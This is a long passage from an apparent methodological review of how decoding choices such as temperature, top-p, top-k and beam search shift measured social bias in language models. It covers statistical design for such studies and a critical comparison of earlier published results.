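*Debias It Yourself* uses ten prompts with 100 continuations each for each group. If ρ is 0.1, those 1,000 texts carry as much information as 1,000 / 10.9, or about 92, independent texts. If the level is 0.30 and the two groups' results are independent, the standard error of the gap is 6.8 points. A researcher who treats all 1,000 texts as independent would calculate 2.0 points and would call many chance differences significant.

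| Prompts × continuations | Texts per group | Effective number | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 6.8 points |
| 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 6.5 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Generating ten times as many continuations per prompt barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the same 1,000 texts over 100 prompts cuts it by more than half. The correlation of 0.1 is hypothetical, but naive standard errors can be this far off in practice. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

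Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes shared error to the choice of judging model and the wording of its instructions, as well as to prompts. In applications to safety and ideology, naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones. These errors don't shrink as a study adds texts, so naive intervals miss the true value more often in larger datasets. Messing treats prompts as random draws but temperature as fixed, because researchers choose temperatures deliberately. This treatment also suits a decoding study. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, likewise separate the two kinds of variance for a political questionnaire.

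*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that only the variation within questions matters if nobody wants to generalise beyond a specific set. A company whose product always sends the same ten prompts can therefore drop the term B / P, which lowers the standard error in the example to 1.9 points. A study that uses ten templates to draw conclusions about how a model treats women needs to keep the term, because it could just as well have used ten other templates.

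Greedy decoding yields only one observation per prompt, so ten prompts give ten observations, however often the researcher repeats them. At a level of 0.30, the standard error of the gap would be about 20 points. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make results look more stable. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, greedy decoding rounds every question to 0 or 1. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller makes an exception for studies of the temperature itself, which include decoding comparisons, but these still need many more prompts for greedy decoding than for sampling.

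### Pairing by template

If both groups appear in the same templates, the researcher can calculate a gap for each template and average the gaps. A template that brings out negative text about everyone then raises both levels and leaves the gap alone. With r as the correlation between the two groups' true levels across templates,

variance of the paired gap = [2B × (1 − r) + 2W / K] / P.

In the example with ten prompts, r = 0.8 reduces the standard error from 6.8 points to 3.5. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang shows that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang measured accuracy, however, and pairing may help less with bias if templates affect it less consistently.

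The decoding settings can also be paired. For each template, the researcher computes the gap under both settings and subtracts one from the other. Suppose ten templates give changes of 12, −3, 8, 5, −6, 14, 2, 9, −1 and 10 points. The average is 5 points and the standard deviation is 6.75, so the standard error is 6.75/√10, or 2.1. With so few templates, the interval should use the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8 points, and the p-value is 0.04.

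A randomization test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If decoding had no effect on the gap, the two settings' labels would be interchangeable on each template, so each change would be as likely to be negative as positive. The ten templates in this example allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and 54 of them give an average change at least 5 points away from zero, for a p-value of 0.053. The two tests fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so it is better to call the evidence borderline than to pick the more favorable result.

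Some bias studies use this test. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, apply it to the effect of grammatical errors in prompts. When they compare two models, they use each item's change between conditions as its value, which is what a decoding study needs. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combines randomization tests with bootstrap intervals and draws 25 continuations per prompt.

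### A bootstrap over prompts

The bootstrap imitates the drawing of a new set of prompts by drawing repeatedly from the existing ones. For a change in gap it works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's level under each setting, separately for every template.
2. Draw as many templates as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. For each drawn template, take all its results together: both groups, both settings and every continuation.
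4. Average the change in gap over the drawn templates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and sort the averages.
6. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% interval.

The third step preserves the pairing and the similarity between continuations. Martorell and colleagues resample this way up to 5,000 times. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because the answers are related. A bias study with templates such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ had a job as" should likewise keep near-duplicates together. The continuations within a template don't need to be resampled separately, since the template's levels already include their noise.

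For the ten changes above, the bootstrap interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, which is narrower than the t interval. The bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty when there are few templates, so a study with fewer than a few dozen should also report the t interval. Shuffling labels is safer for distances because of the failure that Lum and colleagues found.

Designs with missing or unequal cells are easier to handle with a mixed-effects logistic regression. This model predicts each text's label from the group, the setting and their combination, and gives each prompt its own baseline. The coefficient for the combination measures the change in gap on the odds scale. The model should also let the effects of group and setting vary by prompt, or the standard error will be too small.

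### Sharing random seeds across settings

Noise within prompts can also shrink without extra texts if the two settings use the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed this idea for comparing models. They show that

variance with separate random numbers = variance with shared random numbers + 2 × covariance of the two scores.

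Sharing random numbers therefore helps whenever it makes the two models tend to succeed and fail together. On computer science questions, a comparison of two small Llama models needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The reduction was as high as 75% for very similar models, but there was no reduction for very different ones. Sharing doesn't change either model's average, because it affects only which outputs are paired.

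Corvelo Benz and colleagues' method should work well for comparing decoding settings, though they didn't use it for that. A sampler can pick a token by adding a random number to each token's log-probability and taking the largest sum. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this chooses each token with exactly its assigned probability. Truncation removes some tokens and raises the log-probabilities of the others by equal amounts, so the remaining sums keep their order. Given the same random numbers, top-p sampling therefore chooses the same token as reference sampling unless truncation has removed that token. At p = 0.99, at least 82% of 20-token continuations would be identical under the two settings. At p = 0.9, the guaranteed share is only 12%, although the actual share is higher because the retained tokens usually hold more than 90% of the probability.

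The benefit of sharing seeds between decoders fades once two texts differ in one token, because the model then computes different distributions for the rest. A comparison of temperatures 0.5 and 1.5 would probably gain little. Greedy decoding and ordinary beam search use no random numbers, so the method doesn't apply to them. The researcher has to reset the seed for every continuation, because texts of different lengths use different amounts of random numbers. The analysis must also be paired, since the two sets of texts are no longer independent. Sharing seeds doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so it can't make up for a small prompt set.

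### Correcting for many comparisons

The grid described earlier had 40 settings, 39 of which can be compared with reference sampling. If none of them changed the gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 86%. The tests share a baseline, which lowers this figure somewhat, but a false discovery remains likely.

Two common corrections for multiple comparisons are Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, which suits a claim that a particular setting is fairer. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts some false discoveries but keeps their expected share below 5%, which suits a broad search for settings to test again on new prompts. It compares the smallest p-value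 with 0.05 / m, the second with 2 × 0.05 / m and so on, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it together with all smaller ones. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.035 and 0.20, Holm's method accepts two results and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

Either method works only if it includes every comparison the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models, not just those the user wants to report. In a bias study, the comparisons also include those made with extra scorers, group pairs and formulas.

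Running fewer tests is often better than correcting for many. A researcher who expects the gap to shrink steadily as temperature rises can test for a single trend across all temperatures. Martorell and colleagues tested for a trend across the size of the affected party, coding an individual as 0, a group as 1 and a society as 2. A trend test can miss a gap that widens and then narrows, as the gap did in one of the toy examples, so the researcher should still plot the gap at every setting.

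### Finding a change of 5 points

The number of templates a study needs depends on the smallest change it wants to detect. Miller gives a formula for the difference between two models. A change in gap involves four levels instead of two, and the formula becomes

templates needed = 7.85 × (V + 4W / K) / (change in gap)².

V is the variance across templates of the true change in gap. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at a significance threshold of 0.05. It is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers are rounded quantiles of the normal distribution. The formula assumes equal numbers of continuations, similar variances and separate random seeds.

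Suppose that W is 0.189, as in the example with a level of 0.30, and that the true change in gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that V is 0.01. For a change of 5 points:

| Continuations per template, group and setting | Templates needed | Total texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,405 | 9,620 |
| 20 | 151 | 12,080 |
| 100 | 56 | 22,400 |
| 500 | 37 | 74,000 |

Detecting a change of 5 points takes at least 32 templates, however many continuations are sampled, because templates differ in how they respond to decoding. Templates take more effort to write than continuations take to generate, so about 56 templates with 100 continuations each is a reasonable compromise. With ten templates and 100 continuations each, a study could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. Detecting a change of 2.5 points takes four times as many templates as detecting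 a change of 5. A study that compares 39 settings with the baseline and has to pass Holm's strictest threshold needs 116 templates instead of 56.

V is the least certain input, and researchers can estimate it from a pilot with about 20 templates. Greedy decoding makes V much larger because the greedy gap on a template can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the two groups receive different labels on one template in five, the gap's variance is about 0.2, and a comparison between greedy decoding and sampling would need around 600 templates.

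A study that finds no significant change should also report how large a change it could have missed, a step Kaplan makes a standard part of the method. If the 95% interval for the change in gap runs from −2 to 3 points, the study has ruled out a change of 5 points in either direction. An interval from −9 to 11 rules out very little, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that decoding has no effect.

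## What comparisons on base models found, and why they disagree

In 2021 and 2022, three groups of researchers compared decoding algorithms on base models, which are trained only to predict text, without the later training that makes a chat assistant. Their conclusions conflict on the effects of random sampling and beam search. One group found that more random sampling produces more negative text, and another found that it produces less. One found that beam search was the least biased algorithm, and another found that it could be the most toxic. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the conflict apply to any later comparison.

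### One setting per algorithm

Sheng and colleagues added a decoding experiment to their 2021 survey because they found little research on the subject. They tested versions of GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet with 110 to 117 million parameters, using one setting per algorithm: greedy decoding, beam search with 16 beams, top-k with k = 40 at a temperature of 0.7, and top-p with p = 0.95.

For the distance measures, they generated one text for each of 730 prompts about countries, occupations and people's names, and scored the texts with VADER. The table gives individual fairness scores, where lower is fairer, and the number of different words across all the texts.

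| Model | Quantity | Greedy | Beam | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Individual fairness | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| | Vocabulary | 440 | 349 | 1,235 | 2,074 |
| GPT-2 | Individual fairness | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | Vocabulary | 880 | 845 | 2,117 | 3,443 |
| XLNet | Individual fairness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | Vocabulary | 537 | 217 | 1,685 | 2,991 |

Beam search had the best score in every model, tied with greedy decoding in GPT-2. It also had the smallest vocabulary, and apart from that tie, ranking the algorithms by score gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest vocabulary. Sheng and colleagues pointed out that variety may be confounding the comparison. With one text per prompt, varied text gets a worse distance score even if the model has no bias, as in the earlier example of sampling noise. Some of the beam-search texts also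 had almost no content. XLNet's averaged 8.1 words including the prompt, and one was "Raven is known for her work."

Beam search also did better on the other two measures, but by smaller margins. In GPT-2, group fairness was 0.07 for beam search and 0.12 for top-p, and the gendered-word co-occurrence score was 1.90 for beam search and 2.00 for top-p.

For regard, Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts per group with each sampling algorithm. They left out greedy decoding and beam search, which give only ten texts per group. These are the shares of GPT-2's texts with negative regard:

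| Groups | Top-k | Gap | Top-p | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay / straight | 53% / 18% | 35 | 53% / 31% | 22 |
| Black / White | 35% / 24% | 11 | 46% / 36% | 10 |
| Man / woman | 31% / 21% | 10 | 36% / 30% | 6 |

Top-p produced a larger share of negative texts, but the gaps between groups were smaller. The gap between gay and straight people shrank only because the texts about straight people became more negative. Results for the other two models were similar. Across all three, the negative share was higher under top-p for 16 of 18 combinations of model and group, and seven of the nine gaps were smaller. However, under the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes, a study with only ten prompts can reliably detect only changes in gap of about 12 points or more, and only two of the nine changes are that large.

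The experiment also can't show that the truncation rule caused the difference. Sheng and colleagues ran top-k at a temperature of 0.7 and list no temperature for top-p, which suggests they used the default of 1. The higher temperature could have caused the extra negative text.

Their sentiment results came from 2,019 prompts in African American English and 2,019 equivalents in a variety associated with white Americans. For GPT-2 on the African American English prompts, moving from beam search to top-p raised the negative share from 14% to 20% and the positive share even more, from 18% to 31%, so the more varied text was more emotional in both directions. Regard did not follow this pattern. When GPT-2 wrote about straight people, switching from top-k to top-p raised the negative share by 13 points and lowered the positive share by 13 points, while the neutral share hardly changed.

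### Full sweeps on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Dhamala and colleagues criticised testing each algorithm at a single setting and ran the sweeps of top-p, top-k and temperature described earlier. They measured variety by the entropy of three-word sequences, which is high when a collection of texts seldom repeats them. Negative regard and negative sentiment both rose with variety, with correlations above 0.83 on the templates and above 0.90 on the BOLD prompts for every algorithm.

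In GPT-2, changing k alone made the share of negative regard vary from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people and from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians.

A word count supports the finding without relying on a trained classifier. Dhamala and colleagues counted negative words using a list of 4,783. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, negative words increased from 0.34% to 1.67% of all words in texts about Christians and from 2.26% to 2.63% in texts about atheists. Because these are percentages, longer texts don't automatically raise them.

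In the same figures, gaps narrowed as variety increased because the better-treated group started far lower and rose faster. The regard figures given earlier show the same pattern for women and men. The toy example behaves this way too, because flattening a distribution moves every probability towards the middle, and a lower probability moves further.

The order of the groups could also change with the decoding settings. GPT-2 produced negative text less often about Christians than about Muslims at low values of p, and the order reversed at about p = 0.65. In GPT-Neo, the order of Black and White people reversed near k = 250. Sampling noise can also reverse the order of two groups with nearly equal levels, and Dhamala and colleagues do not test whether the groups differ on either side of the crossing. The reversals are therefore weaker evidence than the rise in negative text.

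In their comparison, all three algorithms could reach about the same combination of quality, variety and negativity with enough tuning. The plots still showed some differences. At equal variety, top-k produced somewhat less negative text, while top-p offered more settings that combined good writing with a low share of negative text.

Dhamala and colleagues also concluded that negativity was unrelated to quality, which crowdworkers rated on 150 texts per setting. But ten of their twelve correlations between the two are negative, meaning that better-rated text was less negative, and three of the four in the temperature sweep are −0.84 or stronger. Temperature may have driven both quality and negativity, but the correlations don't rule out that poor writing inflated the negative scores.

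Neither study included reference sampling. Sheng and colleagues came closest with a top-p of 0.95, and Dhamala and colleagues with a temperature of 0.9 or a k of 2,000. Both groups used the Transformers library, whose default of k = 50 would have cut these distributions further unless they overrode it. Their results therefore show how the settings differ, but not whether any of them made the text more negative than sampling from the model's own distribution would have.

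### Six models and the opposite result

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, tested GPT-2 Large, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three sizes of GPT-3. Their prompts combined "Black" or "White" with ten phrases about respect and ten about occupation, one of which is listed twice. They generated 150 texts of 50 tokens for each prompt and setting. To label toxicity, they masked the group's name and used a BERT classifier they had trained on online comments. They labelled negative sentiment with VADER.

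Das and Balke changed one parameter at a time and held another fixed. The temperature sweeps ran from 0.2 to 0.9 in eight steps, with p fixed at 0.3 or 0.9, or k fixed at 10, 50 or 90. The top-p sweeps also had eight steps, at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.9. The top-k sweeps had six steps, from 10 to 110. For each sweep, they calculated the rank correlation between the parameter and the share of bad texts.

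Toxicity and negative sentiment fell as temperature rose, in every model and for both groups. Raising p had the same effect at a temperature of 0.9, but no consistent effect at 0.3. Das and Balke explain that a flatter distribution gives neutral words more probability and biased words less. This explanation assumes that the biased words are among the most probable before the distribution is flattened.

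Das and Balke found no effect of k, but they tested a range in which k changes the text little, as the earlier diversity table suggests. Dhamala and colleagues tested values up to 2,000, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Under beam search with more than 20 beams, GPT-2 Large was more toxic than under any setting of top-k or top-p, although its negative sentiment was not unusually high. Das and Balke call this a "bias likelihood trap". A wide search comes closer to finding the most probable text, which may contain a toxic phrase if the model has learned to associate that phrase strongly with a group.

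The evidence for the trap is weak because ordinary beam search returns one text per prompt. Generating 150 texts adds no information if they are identical, so each level may rest on only ten texts. If eight of the ten were toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the true level would be 44% to 97%. The classifier's labels are also uncertain, since only 58% of the comments it labelled toxic in its own test data were toxic, despite an overall accuracy of 98%.

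Das and Balke also showed that comparing algorithms at a single setting can mislead. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2 Large was more toxic with k = 70 than with p = 0.6, but less toxic with k = 50. They found no trend in toxicity as k changed, so the reversal may be noise, in which case a researcher who tested only one of these k values would have ranked the algorithms by chance.

### Correlations and p-values that don't fit together

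The p-values in Das and Balke's tables can't be right. The p-value of a rank correlation depends on the size of the correlation and the number of points, and every sweep of temperature or top-p has eight points. The recalculated values below use the standard formula.

| Sweep | Printed correlation | Printed p-value | p-value for eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity over top-p at T = 0.3, GPT-2 Large | 0.97 | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
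| Sentiment over temperature at k = 90, GPT-Neo 2.7B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment over temperature at k = 50, GPT-2 Large | −0.38 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| Sentiment over temperature at p = 0.9, GPT-3 Curie | −0.55 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

Many of the wrong p-values are a tenth of the correct ones, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. For example, a correlation of −0.48 appears once with p = 0.23, which is correct, and once with p = 0.023. Some correlations may also have been copied by mistake. In the temperature sweep at k = 50, the three sentiment correlations for Black people are identical on the respect and occupation prompts (−0.38, −0.29 and −0.9).

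These errors affect the conclusions because Das and Balke treated any correlation with a p-value above 0.05 as no correlation. They also set aside significant positive correlations as artefacts of random generation, because such correlations never formed a majority for any type of sweep.

That rule discards a pattern in the top-p results at a temperature of 0.3. Of the 48 correlations, 16 are 0.71 or higher, which is significant for eight points by the standard formula. Chance alone would produce about one. Only four are −0.71 or lower. Six of the 16 have printed p-values of 0.06 to 0.30, although five of those six correlations are at least 0.85. Fourteen of the 16 come from the open models, with six in eight sweeps for GPT-2 Large and four for each of the two GPT-Neo models. The three GPT-3 models have two between them. At low temperature, raising p often made the open models more negative,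 as Dhamala and colleagues found.

The temperature result is better supported, provided the correlations themselves are correct. Of the 168 temperature correlations, 159 are negative. With recalculated p-values, a little over half of the 168 are significant and negative, and five are significant and positive. The sweeps share prompts and models, so they aren't 168 independent tests, but so many negative correlations are hard to attribute to noise. The effect is clearer for toxicity than for sentiment.

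### Whether temperature raises or lowers negativity

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting findings on temperature. Dhamala and colleagues and Das and Balke both tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on prompts about Black and White people, with openings such as "worked as" and "was regarded as", and both used VADER. Dhamala and colleagues report seeing no group's share of negative text fall as variety rose. But for this model, all 20 of Das and Balke's correlations between temperature and negative sentiment are negative.

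| | Dhamala and colleagues | Das and Balke |
|---|---|---|
| Text scored | one sentence | 50 tokens |
| VADER threshold for a negative text | −0.25 | 0.5 on the negative side |
| Temperatures | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Truncation during the temperature sweep | none stated | top-p or top-k |
| Negative sentiment as temperature rises | increases | decreases |

In the toy example, a lower temperature makes text more negative only when the negative continuation is the most probable one. Xu, He and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022). They used GPT-2 Large and CTRL to generate up to 200 tokens after each of 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 highly toxic web openings, and used Perspective to score toxicity throughout.

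After the story prompts, lower temperatures reduced toxicity. Raising p made no difference until it reached about 0.9 in GPT-2 Large and 0.8 in CTRL, which suggests that the toxic words were among the least probable. After the toxic openings, the trends reversed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the toxic words had become some of the most probable. The printed numbers support this only in part. As k rose from 10 to 40, GPT-2 Large's average toxicity after the toxic openings fell from 49.2 to 47.0, which fits their explanation. But it also fell after the story prompts, from 21.6 to 20.9, so the increase they describe must occur at larger values of k.

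The mechanism therefore seems real, and it explains why studies with different prompts can disagree. But it doesn't settle the conflict over GPT-Neo 1.3B, because when two studies give the same model the same opening, the most probable continuation is the same.

Truncation could explain Das and Balke's results for the sweeps with p fixed at 0.3 or k at 10. They cut off the least likely words before they varied the temperature. If the negative words are among those, as Xu and colleagues found for ordinary prompts, a higher temperature can't bring them back. This explanation fits the sweeps at k = 90 less well, because they keep many unlikely words and still show mostly negative correlations.

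Scoring 50 tokens instead of one sentence gives each text more chances to turn negative, but by itself this should raise negativity at every temperature without reversing the trend. Length may distort comparisons more when researchers don't hold it constant. *GLM-130B* (2022), the technical report on a Chinese–English model, describes scoring only the first complete sentence because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length. If varied sampling makes sentences longer, one-sentence scoring will exaggerate the rise in negativity. Sheng and colleagues' GPT-2 texts averaged 15.1 words under beam search and 18.2 under top-p. But the share of negative words also rose, so length can't be the whole explanation.

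Akyürek and colleagues give another reason for doubt. When they lengthened GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts from 10 to 50 tokens, the female-to-male toxicity ratio rose. But the sentiment ratio barely changed, and sentiment is where Dhamala and colleagues' findings differ from Das and Balke's.

**Repetition and thresholds.** Length can reverse the trend if low temperatures make the model repeat itself. Under the VADER formula given earlier, a text reaches Dhamala and colleagues' threshold of −0.25 when its word values sum to −1. If Das and Balke's threshold means an overall score of −0.5, the sum must reach −2.24. One mildly negative sentence may then reach the first threshold but not the second, while three copies of it reach both.

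In an invented example, two researchers use the same model, prompts and scorer, and correctly measure opposite effects of temperature. The first scores only the opening sentence and counts a text as negative if it scores −0.25 or lower. The opening sentence sums to −1, which gives a score of −0.25, in 20% of texts at a low temperature and 30% at a high temperature, so this researcher finds that raising the temperature increases negativity. The second scores 50 tokens of each text and uses a threshold of −0.5. At the low temperature, the model repeats its opening sentence twice, which brings the sum to −3 and the score to −0.61, so the same 20% of texts count as negative. At the high temperature, the model moves on to other subjects, and only 15% of texts collect enough negative words to reach −0.5, so this researcher finds that raising the temperature reduces negativity.

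This is the most plausible explanation of the conflict because it draws on the two clearest differences between the studies and a well-known fault of low-temperature text, but nobody has tested it. It also depends on how Das and Balke applied VADER, because one of VADER's scores is the proportion of a text that is negative, and repeating a sentence would hardly change that. The explanation doesn't extend easily to their toxicity results either, because a trained classifier doesn't score text by adding up words.

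In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) offer some evidence that repetition alone doesn't raise toxicity scores. They trained a small GPT-2 on the RealToxicityPrompts sentences and compared ten-beam search with top-p sampling at 0.9. The beam-search texts were far more repetitive, averaging 2.5 quotation marks each, compared with 0.4 for top-p. Yet about 14.5% of texts were toxic with each algorithm. Repeated insults might still affect a classifier in a way that repeated punctuation doesn't.

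### Whether beam search is the best or the worst

Sheng and colleagues found small distances between groups, while Das and Balke found a high level of toxicity with beam search. These are different measurements, and an algorithm that generated equally toxic text about every group would produce both results. Das and Balke nevertheless present their result as a contradiction of Sheng and colleagues.

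The studies' findings on sentiment don't conflict. Beam search had the lowest share of negative sentiment in all three of Sheng and colleagues' models, and Das and Balke saw nothing unusual in its sentiment. The disagreement is about toxicity, which Sheng and colleagues did not measure.

Other evidence suggests that the toxicity result depends on the prompts. Xu and colleagues, who used 5,000 prompts instead of ten, also found that beam search made GPT-2 Large more toxic after toxic openings, especially with wide beams. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, where the prompts ranged from harmless to toxic, beam search was initially no more toxic than top-p.

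Taori and Hashimoto then retrained the model 13 times on data that included more and more of its own output. Toxicity stayed at 14.5% with top-p but fell to 11.5% with beam search. They explain that sampling roughly reproduces the proportions in the model's distribution, while searching for the most probable text can shift those proportions in either direction. Here most texts were harmless, so beam search shifted the output towards harmless text.

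Machine translation shows the same pull towards the majority, in a form of bias that distances and toxicity scores don't detect. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, beam search produced "she" in 4% of the places where the reference translation had it, compared with 35% for sampling. It also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones. Part of this difference may come from training. To match the two systems on translation quality, the researchers gave the beam-search model only a third of a pass through the training data, and an undertrained model may rely more on the common pronoun. But the tilt towards common pronouns described earlier also appeared in fully trained models.

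So beam search can have the smallest distances between groups, the most toxic text and the fewest women without contradiction. Later work still finds that the answer depends on the measure. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models (2026)*, a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that raising p increased models' agreement with biased statements but left the rate of biased completions between 0.740 and 0.751. The effect of decoding can also be small. When Che and colleagues switched a left-to-right Qwen model from reference sampling to greedy decoding, the share of female characters rose only from 0.786 to 0.817.

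### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most explanations for the temperature conflict concern scoring, so researchers could test them on a single set of texts. GPT-Neo 1.3B is the natural choice because studies on both sides have used it. The researchers would generate 50 tokens per text at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3, once without truncation and once with p = 0.9, and keep every text. They would then rescore these texts, changing one scoring choice at a time.

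| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Most probable continuation | Negativity falls with temperature on prompts where the most probable continuation is negative, and rises on the others |
| Truncation | The trend changes direction between the runs with and without top-p |
| Length | The trend changes direction between the first sentence and the whole text, even after the removal of repeated sentences |
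| Threshold | The trend changes direction when the threshold moves from −0.25 to −0.5 |
| Repetition | The low-temperature texts lose their extra negativity when each repeated sentence counts only once |

The explanations can also combine, as in the invented example, where the trend reverses only if length, repetition and threshold all differ. The analysis should therefore include every combination of the scoring choices. The researchers should use a separate batch of texts to sort the prompts for the first row. If they used the same batch to sort and measure, prompts that looked negative by chance would appear to improve at the other settings.

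Answering the question about beam search requires more prompts rather than more scoring, because each beam width yields only one text per prompt. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a toxicity level, let alone a gap between groups. Based on the earlier estimate for greedy decoding, researchers would need several hundred templates, each filled in with every group's name. They would report each group's toxicity as well as the gap. Das and Balke's account predicts that toxicity rises with the number of beams, mainly on templates where the model already favours a toxic phrase under reference sampling. If the small distances in Sheng and colleagues' study came only from dull, repetitive text, beam search should lose its advantage once the researchers subtract the distance expected by chance.

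## How much decoding matters in chat, reasoning and diffusion models

Most people now use chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions and write answers people prefer. In studies from 2025 and 2026, changing the temperature or top-p usually moved a chat model's bias score by less than ten points, but on one coding benchmark the change reached 37 points. Diffusion models add another decoding choice, what order to write the words in, which can change how often women appear in stories.

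### How chat training narrows the choice

With only two possible continuations, lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution can shift their probabilities by at most that of the less likely one. Greedy decoding can therefore lower the probability of a negative continuation by 30 points if a base model gives it 0.30, but by only 2 points if a chat model gives it 0.02. High temperatures can cause larger shifts, since T = 2 raises 0.02 to 0.125, but most bias studies stop at T = 1. A narrow distribution can also be unfair, because if the chat model gives the negative continuation 0.98, sharpening and truncation can only raise that probability.

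Several studies have measured the narrowing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the distribution of the first token during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Entropy fell steadily, mainly because the model became more confident in answers that earned high rewards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable replies, lowered entropy more in larger models. If the same pattern holds for bias, tests on the small open models that researchers usually study may overstate the effect of decoding in the largest ones. Meaning narrows as well as wording. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), instruction-tuned Qwen models that wrote comments on news stories produced a smaller variety of meanings than the base models.

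The same temperature therefore produces different amounts of variety in different models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. On a set of competition mathematics questions at T = 0.6, the base model's outputs had an entropy of 0.47 and the trained version's had 0.22. The trained version needed T = 0.9 to reach 0.47. A comparison of a base model and its trained version should match them on entropy as well as on temperature.

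Chat training also differs from lowering the temperature. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the exact probabilities with which models pick a number from a range. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy in every pair of base and tuned models, sometimes until one number was almost certain, while truncation usually had a small effect by comparison. But the tuned model's most likely number couldn't be predicted from the base model, whereas a lower temperature would only have made the base model's top choice more likely. A chat model's stereotypes may likewise differ from those of its base model, so results from GPT-2 are a poor guide to whether a change in decoding will raise or lower bias in its successors.

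Further training can also widen the distribution. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave World Values Survey questions to two versions of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They prompted one version to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives. The other had extra training on Reddit posts by members of that group. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased the variance of the prompted version's answers from 0.068 to 0.078, on a 0-to-1 answer scale. The Reddit-trained version had a variance of 0.104 even at 0.6. The prompted version's answers varied less than those of real people at every temperature.

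None of this measures the effect of decoding on bias. A direct test of whether chat training changes that effect would run a base model and its chat version on the same demographic prompts and decoding settings, then compare how much the demographic gap changes in each. The bias studies below tested only chat-trained models, so they show how much decoding matters in those models but not whether chat training is the reason.

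### Bias in generated code

Some kinds of bias are easy to detect in code because they are written as explicit rules, such as one that awards points for being male. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked models to complete programs that rank job candidates, college applicants or patients. Their bias rate is the share of programs that give different scores to different groups, such as women and men or people with high and low incomes.

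They tested six temperatures from 0 to 1 on two models. The bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which they told to think step by step, fell from 0.51 at T = 0 to 0.43 at T = 1. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model trained to write out its thinking before it answers, stayed between 0.62 and 0.64, higher than Llama's at every temperature.

Some of Llama's improvement may come from worse code, since its quality score fell from 0.71 to 0.65 over the same range. An automatic checker looks for rules that use a sensitive attribute, so a program that breaks off before reaching such a rule would probably be counted as unbiased. In the same study, telling Llama 2 13B to think step by step lowered its bias rate from 0.80 to 0.18 and its quality score from 0.80 to 0.27. The quality score counts coding errors and poor style, so it doesn't show how many programs were too broken to judge.

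Temperature was also one of the weaker influences on Llama's bias rate. Moving the sensitive attributes from the front to the back of the prompt's list lowered the rate almost as much as changing the temperature did, from 0.504 to 0.437. Raising the limit on Llama's reasoning from 64 to 2,048 tokens lowered the rate from 0.56 to 0.35, again with a loss of quality.

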